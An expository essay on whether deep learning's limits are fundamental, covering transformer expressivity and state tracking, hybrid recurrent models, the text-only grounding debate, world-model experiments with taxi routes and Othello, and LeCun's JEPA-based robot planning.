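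The last row helps to explain why some papers describe transformers as Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, while others prove that they can't add up a row of bits with confidence. The two results describe the same kind of network under different conditions. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, traces the first claim to a construction by Pérez and colleagues that uses unlimited steps and numbers of unlimited precision. The survey adds that, to imitate a computation of *T* steps, a transformer needs bits of precision proportional to log *T* and a number of tokens proportional to *T*. Without the extra tokens, the TC⁰ bound applies again.

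According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), the underlying reason is that information moves only upwards through the layers in a single pass, so an early layer can't use a result that appears in a late one. Writing a token sends the result back to the early layers. Latent reasoning models do the same without words, by passing back a vector or repeating some layers.

### The limit covers some networks without attention

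If the limit came from attention, replacing attention would remove it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested this on state-space models, the family that includes Falcon Mamba. With *h* as the internal state and *x* as the new token, the update is

$$h_i=A_i\,h_{i-1}+B_i\,x_i$$

State-space models look like recurrent networks, and their designers hoped they would track states the way those networks do. In S4, an early state-space model, the matrix *A* is the same at every step. In Mamba, *A* depends on the input but is diagonal, so it only stretches or shrinks each entry of the state separately. In both cases a fixed-depth circuit can compute the state without working through each step, so both designs lie within TC⁰. If the unproved assumption used for transformers holds, neither design can follow the cups at every length. Part of the reason in Mamba is that diagonal matrices give the same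 product in any order, while the order of the swaps matters.

The repair is small. If *A* can be any matrix that the input selects, each rearrangement of five cups becomes a 5 × 5 matrix of 0s and 1s, and multiplying the matrices carries out the rearrangements. One layer is enough. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent layer, does something similar with a restricted set of matrices. In its original form, the update could turn two entries into their average, after which the network can't tell them apart. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a version that doubles one term, so that the update can swap the entries:

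$$I-kk^{\top}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

A computer can still multiply these matrices in pairs, so training remains highly parallel. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* speculates that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and that this may be a weakness of scaling itself. This seems right for designs that finish in a fixed number of rounds. But a design whose number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input length avoids these limits and is still fast enough to train at scale.

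Recurrent networks have a fixed-size state, so they can't store an arbitrarily long list and later return any item in it. A transformer can, because it can look back at the whole list. The table compares the designs on both tasks, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

| Network | Follow the cups at any length | Look up any item in a list of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, answering at once | No | Yes |
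| S4 or Mamba | No | No |
| Gated DeltaNet with swaps | Yes | No |
| Hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer that writes each step | Yes | Yes |

A hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network can also do tasks that neither can do alone. For example, a program might keep five variables, swap their values many times, then use one of them to pick an item from a long list. Merrill, Li and colleagues proved that a hybrid can find that item in one pass, while a pure transformer can't keep track of the variables and a pure recurrent network can't store the list.

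### What networks learn in practice

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) ran the largest experiment on these tasks, in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained 20,910 models by gradient descent on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols. They tested the models on strings of 41 to 500 symbols to see whether they had learned the rule or only the training cases. The models answered without writing intermediate steps. Some of the recurrent networks had extra memory, either a stack, where only the top item is accessible, or a tape that the network can move along. The table shows the average accuracy of the best of ten runs on five of the tasks. Guessing scores 50%, or 20% on sorting.

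| Task | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM (recurrent network with gates) | Recurrent network with stack | Recurrent network with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | 62.3% | 62.0% | 60.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a string twice | 52.8% | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Sort symbols | 91.9% | 27.9% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 70.7% |
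| Multiply binary numbers | 52.2% | 50.0% | 53.1% | 52.7% | 58.5% |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that neural networks in general can't learn exact rules, since networks trained by gradients learned most of these tasks and kept following the rule on strings more than ten times as long as the training strings. They also suggest that the right kind of memory matters more than extra data. Delétang and colleagues found that more training did not help the transformers generalize, even when they fitted the training strings perfectly, and suggest that this may set hard limits on scaling.

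Expressivity can't explain all of the failures, though. The transformers scored barely above chance on parity, which Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer solves. Delétang and colleagues suspect the positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the string, because longer strings produce values that never occurred in training. They also acknowledge that the failures show only that their training didn't find working weights, not that none exist.

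In 2024, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal ran experiments on a task closer to the cups. They simplified it by using only the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can reach, and by giving the models the correct answer at every position during training. A one-layer recurrent network learned the task for sequences of every length tested, as did a state-space model with the repaired matrix. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, as the theory predicts.

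But the transformers, S4 and Mamba also needed more layers on a second task with 60 states, one that fixed-depth circuits can solve. The experiment can't show whether these networks are weaker than the circuits or could do the task but didn't learn it in training.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) examines where real models start to fail. It sorts state tracking into four levels, based on kinds of program instruction: setting a value once, replacing a value, updating a value based on its current one (such as adding 5 to *x*), and swapping values between variables. The cups example belongs to the last level. The paper's benchmark, StateBench, includes problems with up to 64,000 changes.

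Transformers trained on StateBench did not generalize to longer problems on the easiest of its four levels, and on the hardest they did not learn to solve problems of the lengths they were trained on. Models with recurrent layers fully solved the first three levels on long problems but had only limited success on the fourth, even though some of them can represent a solution. Commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their scores fell as problems grew longer, almost to zero on the hardest.

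The study also shows that a theorem can depend heavily on details that seem minor. An earlier proof held that recurrent networks of a certain type can't compute parity, because their updates lack the negative values that let a state flip back and forth. That proof assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round when they run these networks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a network of this type that exploits rounding errors to distinguish strings of even and odd length, a closely related task. Precision also matters for transformers. Softmax attention with fixed precision can handle only the first level of the hierarchy under one common model of rounding, while an idealized transformer whose precision grows with the input can handle the first three.

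Better expressivity also seems to help with ordinary language, though the reason is unclear. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, is based on Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size, but replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. At the end of pretraining it was better than Olmo 3 at mathematics but worse at code, which is surprising because its theoretical advantage is in following programs. After a further stage of training it was slightly better at code too.

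The layers it replaced could see only a limited window of recent text, so part of its advantage on long documents may come from removing that window. Merrill, Li and colleagues say it isn't obvious why the ability to solve special formal problems should make a model learn general knowledge faster, and they offer a theory to explain it. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) proposes looking for the cause by comparing performance on different kinds of tokens. Recurrent layers should help most on tokens that depend on a changing state, and attention should help most on tokens that repeat or close something earlier in the text.

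### From "not in one pass" to "not general intelligence"

Someone could try to turn these results into a case against deep learning in five moves. Each needs its own support.

The TC⁰ bound applies as inputs grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that it doesn't rule out solving hard problems when inputs are short. For the cups, an input can be very long and still count as short in this sense. A transformer layer could carry out one round of pairing, in which attention fetches an earlier result and the small network after it looks up one of 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations. Sixteen such layers would cover 65,536 rearrangements, and thirty would cover about a billion. Large models have enough layers for this, so the bound can't explain why they fail on a few thousand rearrangements. More likely, training does not find the method.

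Chatbots can write intermediate steps, so the limit on a single pass does not apply to them. The practical difficulty is accuracy. If a model writes down a wrong order for the cups, correct updates afterwards keep it wrong, so LeCun's formula applies almost exactly to this task. To have a 90% chance of following 64,000 swaps correctly, the model would need to average no more than about one mistake per 600,000 steps. A model with access to a computer could avoid the problem by writing a short program to do the swaps.

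Proofs about the limits of transformers do not apply to neural networks in general. A recurrent network can follow the cups through a sequence of any length, and a one-layer recurrent network learned a closely related task.

**From what networks can do to what gradient descent finds.** Critics have better evidence about what gradient descent finds than about what networks can do. Training often misses solutions that exist, as with transformers on parity and recurrent models on StateBench's hardest level. But how often this happens depends on the architecture, and the successes in these experiments also came from gradient descent, so the failures don't support a limit common to all gradient-trained networks.

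Limits on exact state tracking would rule out general intelligence only if general intelligence required exact answers to problems of unlimited length. No physical system meets that standard, because all have finite memory, and most people would need to take notes to follow a thousand swaps. Hahn drew a milder conclusion from his proofs. He suggested that since transformers handle natural language so well, language may be easier to approximate than the formal rules linguists use to describe it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* also credits their success to their ability to reread the whole input, which often lets them look up a fact instead of tracking a state. To answer where Alice left her keys, a model can find the last sentence that mentions them. This doesn't work if the keys have changed hands many times and each sentence mentions only the people involved.

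## Is the problem that the models learn from text alone?

Another criticism is aimed at the training data rather than the network's design. A model that has read only words may miss what those words describe. Some critics argue that no amount of text contains meaning. A better-known argument, from Yann LeCun, is that a small child takes in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from nearly all public writing.

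### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself, not only to the people who interpret them. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Harnad's proposed solution included neural networks.

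Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned the problem into a critique of language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only send the kind of reply that usually follows such messages, because it has never seen a coconut or a rope. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

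Their argument rests on a definition. If *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of things that speakers want to communicate, then meaning is a relation between the two:

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

For Bender and Koller, understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. Training text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that no system trained purely to predict text can learn meaning. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the system writes in sequence, so it covers diffusion language models as well as autoregressive ones.

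They also predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They argue that more text would not help, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many replies. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it ignores the possibility that a learner could work out the process that produced the messages and use it to answer new ones.

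Real training data also differs from what the octopus receives. Bender and Koller accept that public Java code contains tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a suitably equipped learner could get partial grounding from them.

### Does meaning need contact with the world?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition. "Justice" has meaning but no object to point to. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, so the objects people have seen can't settle what the term means. Its meaning depends on how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letters and delivery. Text contains many clues to these relations, because people who have the concepts wrote it. They grant that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, but they treat that ability as one part of the word's meaning.

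Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words must connect to things but argue that the connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their statements about it are about uranium, because they learned the word from others in a chain that leads back to the substance. Training text could connect a model to the world in the same way, and they argue that further training on human feedback strengthens the case. They do not claim that such a model understands anything. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from this dependence on people, arguing that language models borrow human solutions to get around the grounding problem without solving it.

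Other replies appeal to the structure that models recover from text. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text had recovered much of the geometry of colour, placing similar colours close together. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a simple linear transformation can map a language model's word vectors onto the vectors of an image model. These results are good evidence that text preserves some of the world's structure. But Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a match in structure can't by itself make a vector refer to anything, since mappings between two sets of objects are easy to find. They describe an experiment in which GPT-3 matched new colour names to numerical colour codes only after it had seen examples of such pairs, and those examples supplied some of the missing grounding.

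*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether language models understand. Part of the dispute is about the word "meaning", which no experiment can settle. But experiments can test whether a model trained only on sequences of symbols learns about whatever produced them.

### Counting bytes

LeCun's argument does not depend on a theory of meaning. As the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports it, a typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes (TB). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with vision supplying the brain with about 2 megabytes (MB) a second:

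$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\ \text{s}\times 2\ \text{MB/s}=115{,}200{,}000\ \text{MB}\approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

Kiến Thức gives the child's total as nearly 100 TB, but the calculation comes to 115 TB. That is about 1.9 times as much data as the model's training text, which is too small a difference to support the argument. If only the number of bytes mattered, a developer could close the gap by doubling the amount of text.

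Bytes are also a poor measure of information, because much of any data stream is predictable from the rest. The small language model in Teoh's experiments on multi-token prediction had a perplexity of about 10.6 on web text. That corresponds to about 3.4 bits of new information per token, though each token takes up 3 bytes, or 24 bits. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens contain about 8.5 TB of information. If a child's four years of visual input could be compressed more than about 14-fold, it would contain less information than the text. Nobody has measured how far it could be compressed, but much of what a child sees repeats what they saw a moment before. In LeCun's count, an hour spent looking at a white ceiling counts as 7.2 gigabytes, the same as 24,000 books of 100,000 tokens each.

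Redundancy is still useful, however, because a learner that improves by predicting needs regularities. Pure noise can't be compressed at all and would teach it nothing. So neither the raw count nor the compressed count measures how useful the data is, which depends on what the learner needs to do. Four years of vision include thousands of falling objects and no organic chemistry, while web text has plenty of chemistry but seldom describes what everyone can see. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of the 115 TB and still reach ordinary human intelligence, so visual data on that scale can't be necessary. But they do learn by touching, hearing and moving, so a learner may still need some contact with the world.

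### Can a list of moves teach a board or a city?

Board games offer a cleaner test because researchers know the exact board position that each list of moves produces. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move using only lists of moves from Othello, a game played with discs on an 8 × 8 board. Its predictions were nearly always legal, and a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal vectors, could identify which discs were where. Karvonen found something similar in a model trained on chess games.

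In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) doubted that legal moves are strong evidence that a model tracks the board. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time without tracking the board. Their stricter test, called compression, checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same position.

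They applied it to taxi routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and transformers trained from scratch learned to predict the next direction. Some trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks through the city. The models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, but they did much worse on the stricter test and when forced to take detours.

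| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next direction is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes when 1% of moves are forced detours | 66% | 64% | about 100% |
| Intersections that a later study could read reliably from the model's vectors | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |

The detours replaced the model's choice with the legal move it ranked lowest. The model trained on random walks was the most robust, but the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes still contained impossible streets and flyovers. When they added errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the model made them, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan's real streets. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

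Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), after examining the internal vectors of the random-walk model. The last row of the table comes from their study. That row counts an intersection only if they could identify it from the vectors at least 90% of the time. To test whether the model uses this map, they changed its vectors as though the taxi were somewhere else. The model's next move then suited the new location in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

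They trace the errors to the model losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions of its internal vectors, and late in a long route the signal for the current intersection weakens until another can overpower it. The training rides started 9 moves from their destination, while the test pairs were typically 32 moves apart. Strengthening the position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of successful routes under heavy detours from 63% to 72%. This fixed only part of the problem, so Vafa and colleagues were right that the model is fragile but wrong about why. Their conclusion holds up better for the models trained on shortest routes, whose internal maps are poor.

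*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48-layer models and found that adding layers helped substantially, while widening them hardly helped. This agrees with the theory that tracking a changing state takes depth. The test routes stayed within the range of the training data, so the results are less comparable with the original ones.

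Every taxi model learned from symbols alone, so the format of the data can't explain why one learned a good map and the others did not. The models were trained on different routes, and on different numbers of them: 91 million sequences for the random walks and 2.9 million for the shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on artificial games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed. Expert games and efficient routes cover only a small part of what is possible. Human writing is selective too, which gives critics a better argument than the octopus does. A model may be able to learn a world model from text in principle, but the text that people happen to write leaves much of the world out.

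The taxi models were not trained on English text, but some writers use the taxi study as evidence about chatbots. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese feature article on world models, attributes the failure on detours to language models having only verbal descriptions of journeys. Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models separately, on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information, but its compression score was only 0.21. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

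### Models that also see and hear

Critiques of text-only training no longer describe the leading models. By 2024, GPT-4o had already been trained on more than text, and developers now commonly train models on a mix of text, images and audio. Bender and Koller never claimed their argument covered such systems. They called adding photographs and records of interaction to the training data an exciting direction, and thought a model could learn meaning to the extent that the added data reflects what speakers intend.

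It is harder to establish how much the extra data has improved spatial and physical reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies in which models trained on several kinds of data matched human judgements better than text-only models did, but those studies compare judgements about words. In 蒋's article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that chatbots still make many mistakes when users upload a map and ask questions about it. If that is right, adding images has not eliminated these mistakes, though her remark doesn't show how much worse the models would be without images. Scores from successive commercial models can't show this either, since much else changes between them. A useful experiment would train one model on text and an otherwise identical model on text with images or video, then give both the same spatial problems in words.

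To explore the limit of this approach, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything people see, hear, feel and do over their lifetimes, and a model that learns to predict the next moment of the recording. The model would know far more about the structure of the world than a language model does, but it would still be predicting records of other people's experience, without acting on anything itself. They conclude that adding senses is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's representations to refer to things, and that text, images and full recordings differ only in how much they reveal about the world.

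### From text to symbols to raw inputs

As models began to learn from more than text, the objection changed. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world does not, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. He argued that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. Like the Waymo comparison, these examples support a criticism of how machines learn rather than of training on text, because self-driving systems learn from cameras and other sensors.

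LeCun said in Seoul that language models suit predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, while most information in the real world is much less predictable. The discreteness of text helps to explain the contrast, because a model can't list a probability for every possible next video frame, any more than for every possible vector. This claim is separate from the one about text-only training, because it concerns the form of the data rather than its source. Many models cut images into tokens, so they still work on discrete symbols even though they are no longer trained on text alone.

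LeCun's objection to predicting raw inputs also covers video. In 蒋's article, from August 2026, he says that reproducing every pixel is the wrong way to build world models, or at least not the best one. Someone who imagines a glass falling off a table expects it to break without working out where each shard will land. LeCun therefore favours predicting an abstract representation, as JEPA does. For him this is a clarification, since he was already arguing in 2024 that a system should work out its answer in an abstract representation before writing it. But it is a new claim when used to answer someone who has pointed to a model trained on video, because it applies to systems trained without any text.

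| Objection | Text-only language model | Model that reads images as tokens | Video model that predicts pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns from text alone | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| It works on discrete symbols | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| It predicts raw inputs | Applies | Applies | Applies |

In the same article, Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project at Google DeepMind, disputes the last objection. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then practised inside its own model of the game and learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a randomly generated world. Its success is evidence that training on raw inputs doesn't prevent planning, at least in a game. Hafner says that it learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest.

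LeCun's most consistent demand is that a system be able to predict the consequences of its actions. He said in Seoul that this applies to any system acting in the real world or the digital one. A model could in principle meet this requirement with any kind of data. The taxi model trained on random walks meets it on a small scale. When Beckmann and colleagues activated its representation of one intersection and fed it a move, the intersection whose representation grew most was the correct next one for 77% of the streets they tested. Manhattan in this experiment has a fixed set of places and no surprises, and Beckmann and colleagues leave open what a model would need in a more complex world.

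## How much of deep learning do the critics' own replacements keep?

LeCun wants systems that can predict the consequences of their actions, and he designed the JEPA for this purpose. It drops text, a vocabulary of tokens and the generation of raw data, but keeps neural networks, gradient-based training and, in practice, the transformer. Most of the other replacements that critics of language models have proposed keep at least as much of deep learning.

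### Predicting a description of the missing part

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a JEPA at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Software cuts each clip into small blocks, 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and removes some of them. An encoder, a network that turns its input into vectors, reads the blocks that remain. A second encoder reads the complete clip. A smaller network, the predictor, receives the first encoder's vectors and the positions of the missing blocks, and has to predict the vectors that the second encoder produced there. The loss is the distance between the two sets of vectors:

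$$L=\lVert P(\Delta, E(x))-\bar E(y)\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is the clip with blocks missing, *y* is the complete clip and Δ marks the missing positions. *E* and *Ē* are the two encoders and *P* is the predictor.

Because the target is a vector rather than pixels, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

### Why a JEPA can learn nothing, and how to stop it

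Because the encoders are free to leave things out, both could learn to give the same vector for every clip. The predictor could then always output that vector, and its error would be zero even though the system had learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A language model can't collapse in this way because its target is a recorded word, which training can't change, whereas a JEPA computes its own target.

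V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by treating its two encoders differently. Gradients update only the first one. The weights of the second are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow m\,\bar\theta+(1-m)\,\theta$$

with *m* just below 1. Training therefore can't reduce the error by directly moving the target towards the prediction. A constant output would still have zero error, so this makes collapse unlikely without ruling it out.

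*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) uses a single encoder and adds a penalty called SIGReg. The penalty pushes the encoder's vectors for each training batch to spread out like a bell curve in every direction. This discourages the encoder from producing the same vector for every input.

Zhang and colleagues found that SIGReg was not enough when they moved from simulations to DROID, a public collection of videos in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The room, lighting and objects change from one DROID video to the next, and these differences account for 75% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 28% in a simulated task with a fixed background. An encoder can satisfy both the prediction loss and SIGReg by representing the room, which is easy to predict, and ignoring the arm, and this made planning useless. They fixed the problem by adding a small network that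 predicts the robot's action from two successive vectors, so the encoder must keep track of the arm. On varied real video, the system therefore needed to predict its own representations and also a recorded fact, the robot's action, much as a language model predicts the next word.

### Planning by searching over actions

Training on video alone teaches V-JEPA 2 nothing about actions, so Assran and colleagues froze the encoder, which has about 1 billion parameters, and trained a new 300-million-parameter transformer on just under 62 hours of DROID video. This system, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the vectors for the frames so far and a proposed movement of the robot's gripper, then predicts the vectors for the next frame.

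To use it, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The encoder turns the goal picture and the current camera image into vectors, *z*_g and *z*. The program draws hundreds of random movements, the predictor works out where each would lead, and the program scores each by its distance from the goal:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T})=\lVert P(a_{1:T};\,s,z)-z_g\rVert_1$$

Here *a*₁ to *a*_T are the movements and *s* is the gripper's current position. The program keeps the best candidates, draws new ones near them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the first movement of the best sequence, the camera takes another image, and the search starts again.

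| Step | Next-token language model | V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The text so far | A video with parts missing, or the frames so far and an action |
| Prediction | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | A vector for each missing or future part |
| Target | The word that came next | Vectors computed by the system's own encoder |
| Main danger in training | Relying on shortcuts in the true text | Collapse |
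| Choosing an output | Sample one token from the probabilities | Search for the action predicted to end nearest the goal |

In a 2026 keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference, LeCun said that a language model does no reasoning while it produces a single token (Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* reproduces the talk in Chinese). A search can spend more computation on a harder choice, and so can a language model by writing a longer chain of thought, but the model doesn't have to compare predicted outcomes.

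### What V-JEPA 2 achieved on robots

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, after training Octo further on all of DROID. Each score in the table comes from 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
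| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance can't explain the lead over Octo at picking and placing. But the set-up clearly matters, because the system succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it alone, even though placing an object requires grasping it.

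People also did part of the planning. For picking and placing, they gave the system three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. In the laboratory whose search settings Assran and colleagues report, the program looked only one movement ahead, and each movement was limited to about 13 centimetres. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

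The comparison with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, bears more directly on LeCun's objection to predicting raw inputs. In one laboratory, Cosmos failed every pick-and-place trial, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. This supports LeCun's claim that generating video is an inefficient way to plan. It is weaker evidence that generation prevents good planning, because Cosmos could consider so few candidates and, as far as Assran and colleagues know, nobody had tried to control a robot with it before. Cosmos also predicts in a compressed space rather than in raw pixels, which makes the two systems more alike than LeCun's objection suggests.

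LeCun's complaint about accumulating errors also applies to his own design. V-JEPA 2-AC is autoregressive, since it predicts each future state partly from its own previous prediction. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that its errors build up over long sequences and that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. A new camera image after each movement limits the errors, much as an error message helps a programming agent recover.

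In the other main tests, which didn't involve robots, V-JEPA 2 was better than earlier systems at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. It scored 39.7, compared with 27.6 for the best previous system, an 8-billion-parameter model built on a language model. V-JEPA 2's predictions were less accurate further into the future. Larger encoders and more video both improved its average score on six recognition tests, so scaling helps JEPAs too.

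### Planning at several levels

To plan further ahead, Zhang and colleagues stacked several JEPAs. Each level has its own representation and takes steps twice as long as the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes a subgoal for the next level down. The bottom level chooses the actual movements.

In their most striking result, a single-level JEPA got a simulated four-legged robot across a maze 18% of the time. The three-level system succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation for planning. As LeCun had hoped, the higher levels of abstraction kept the robot's position and discarded the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead.

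The maze result depends on both subgoals and separate representations, whose effects Zhang and colleagues also separated. When the three-level model planned on a single level but measured distance to the goal in the best of its higher-level representations, it succeeded only 22% of the time. HWM, a rival design that splits the task into subgoals but uses one representation throughout, had a little over half the full three-level system's success rate.

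The advantage did not extend to pushing a T-shaped block, where HWM did about as well as the other system, and both got worse with three or more levels. Zhang and colleagues suspect the recordings were too short, since the three-level model could use only 58% of the training data available to the single-level one. In the block-pushing task and another with a cube, where everything changes at similar speeds, the higher levels discarded little detail. On DROID, the researchers scored plans only by how closely they followed a human operator's path, so the hierarchical system has not yet controlled a real robot.

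*WARP-JEPA* (2026) identifies weaknesses in the planner. At each level, the planner starts from between 25 and 800 random action sequences and improves them by gradient descent. The search often stalls at a poor solution or drifts into situations the predictor wasn't trained on. A bad plan at a high level can also misdirect every level below it.

According to Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku proved that a world model trained only on what actually happened lacks the information to answer some questions about what would have happened otherwise, however much data it has. For example, if an unknown current pushes a boat off course, the model can't work out where the boat would have ended up in the same current on another heading. Their remedy uses the observed outcome to correct the prediction for the other heading. In four simulators, it raised the share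 of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method needs no retraining but works only under certain physical and mathematical conditions. Their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

### A replacement for language models or an addition to them?

LeCun ended his keynote by telling researchers to stop working on generative models and LLMs. He has started a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), to act on this advice. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that AMI had raised $1.03 billion. Investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office valued the Paris company, then less than three months old, at $3.5 billion before the new money. Several of the researchers behind H-JEPA work there.

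Other researchers are adding JEPAs to the systems LeCun wants to replace. A vision-language-action model reads camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) reports that adding a JEPA training objective to one such model, π0.5, raised its average task completion on a real robot from 77.5% to 90.3% in familiar settings and from 72.5% to 84.7% in unfamiliar ones. Each average covers five tasks with ten trials per task. This comparison is better controlled than the one with Octo because both versions start from the same model. It supports the idea that predicting representations teaches something useful, but it gives no reason to remove the language model.

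Simulation results are less informative. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports an average of 97.2% on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, against 97.1% for a model without a JEPA. Both scores are too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish the two models.

Pascale Fung, who co-founded AMI, uses tests of physical understanding to argue for replacement. According to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, she told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that people score almost perfectly on IntPhys 2, which tests intuitions such as that solid objects can't pass through each other. Generative models scored 55.6% or less, and JEPA models did better than general-purpose models but still worse than people. Fung chose the benchmarks and has a stake in the result, and some of the models she compared are as old as GPT-4o, from 2024.

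### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn from what people wrote. He thinks an agent should learn from what happens when it acts. His proposed design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent would never stop learning. It would pick out features of its surroundings, make a goal of bringing each one about, and learn a way of behaving that achieves it, which Sutton calls an option. It would then learn to predict where each option leads and plan with those predictions. OaK is a research plan that nobody has fully built.

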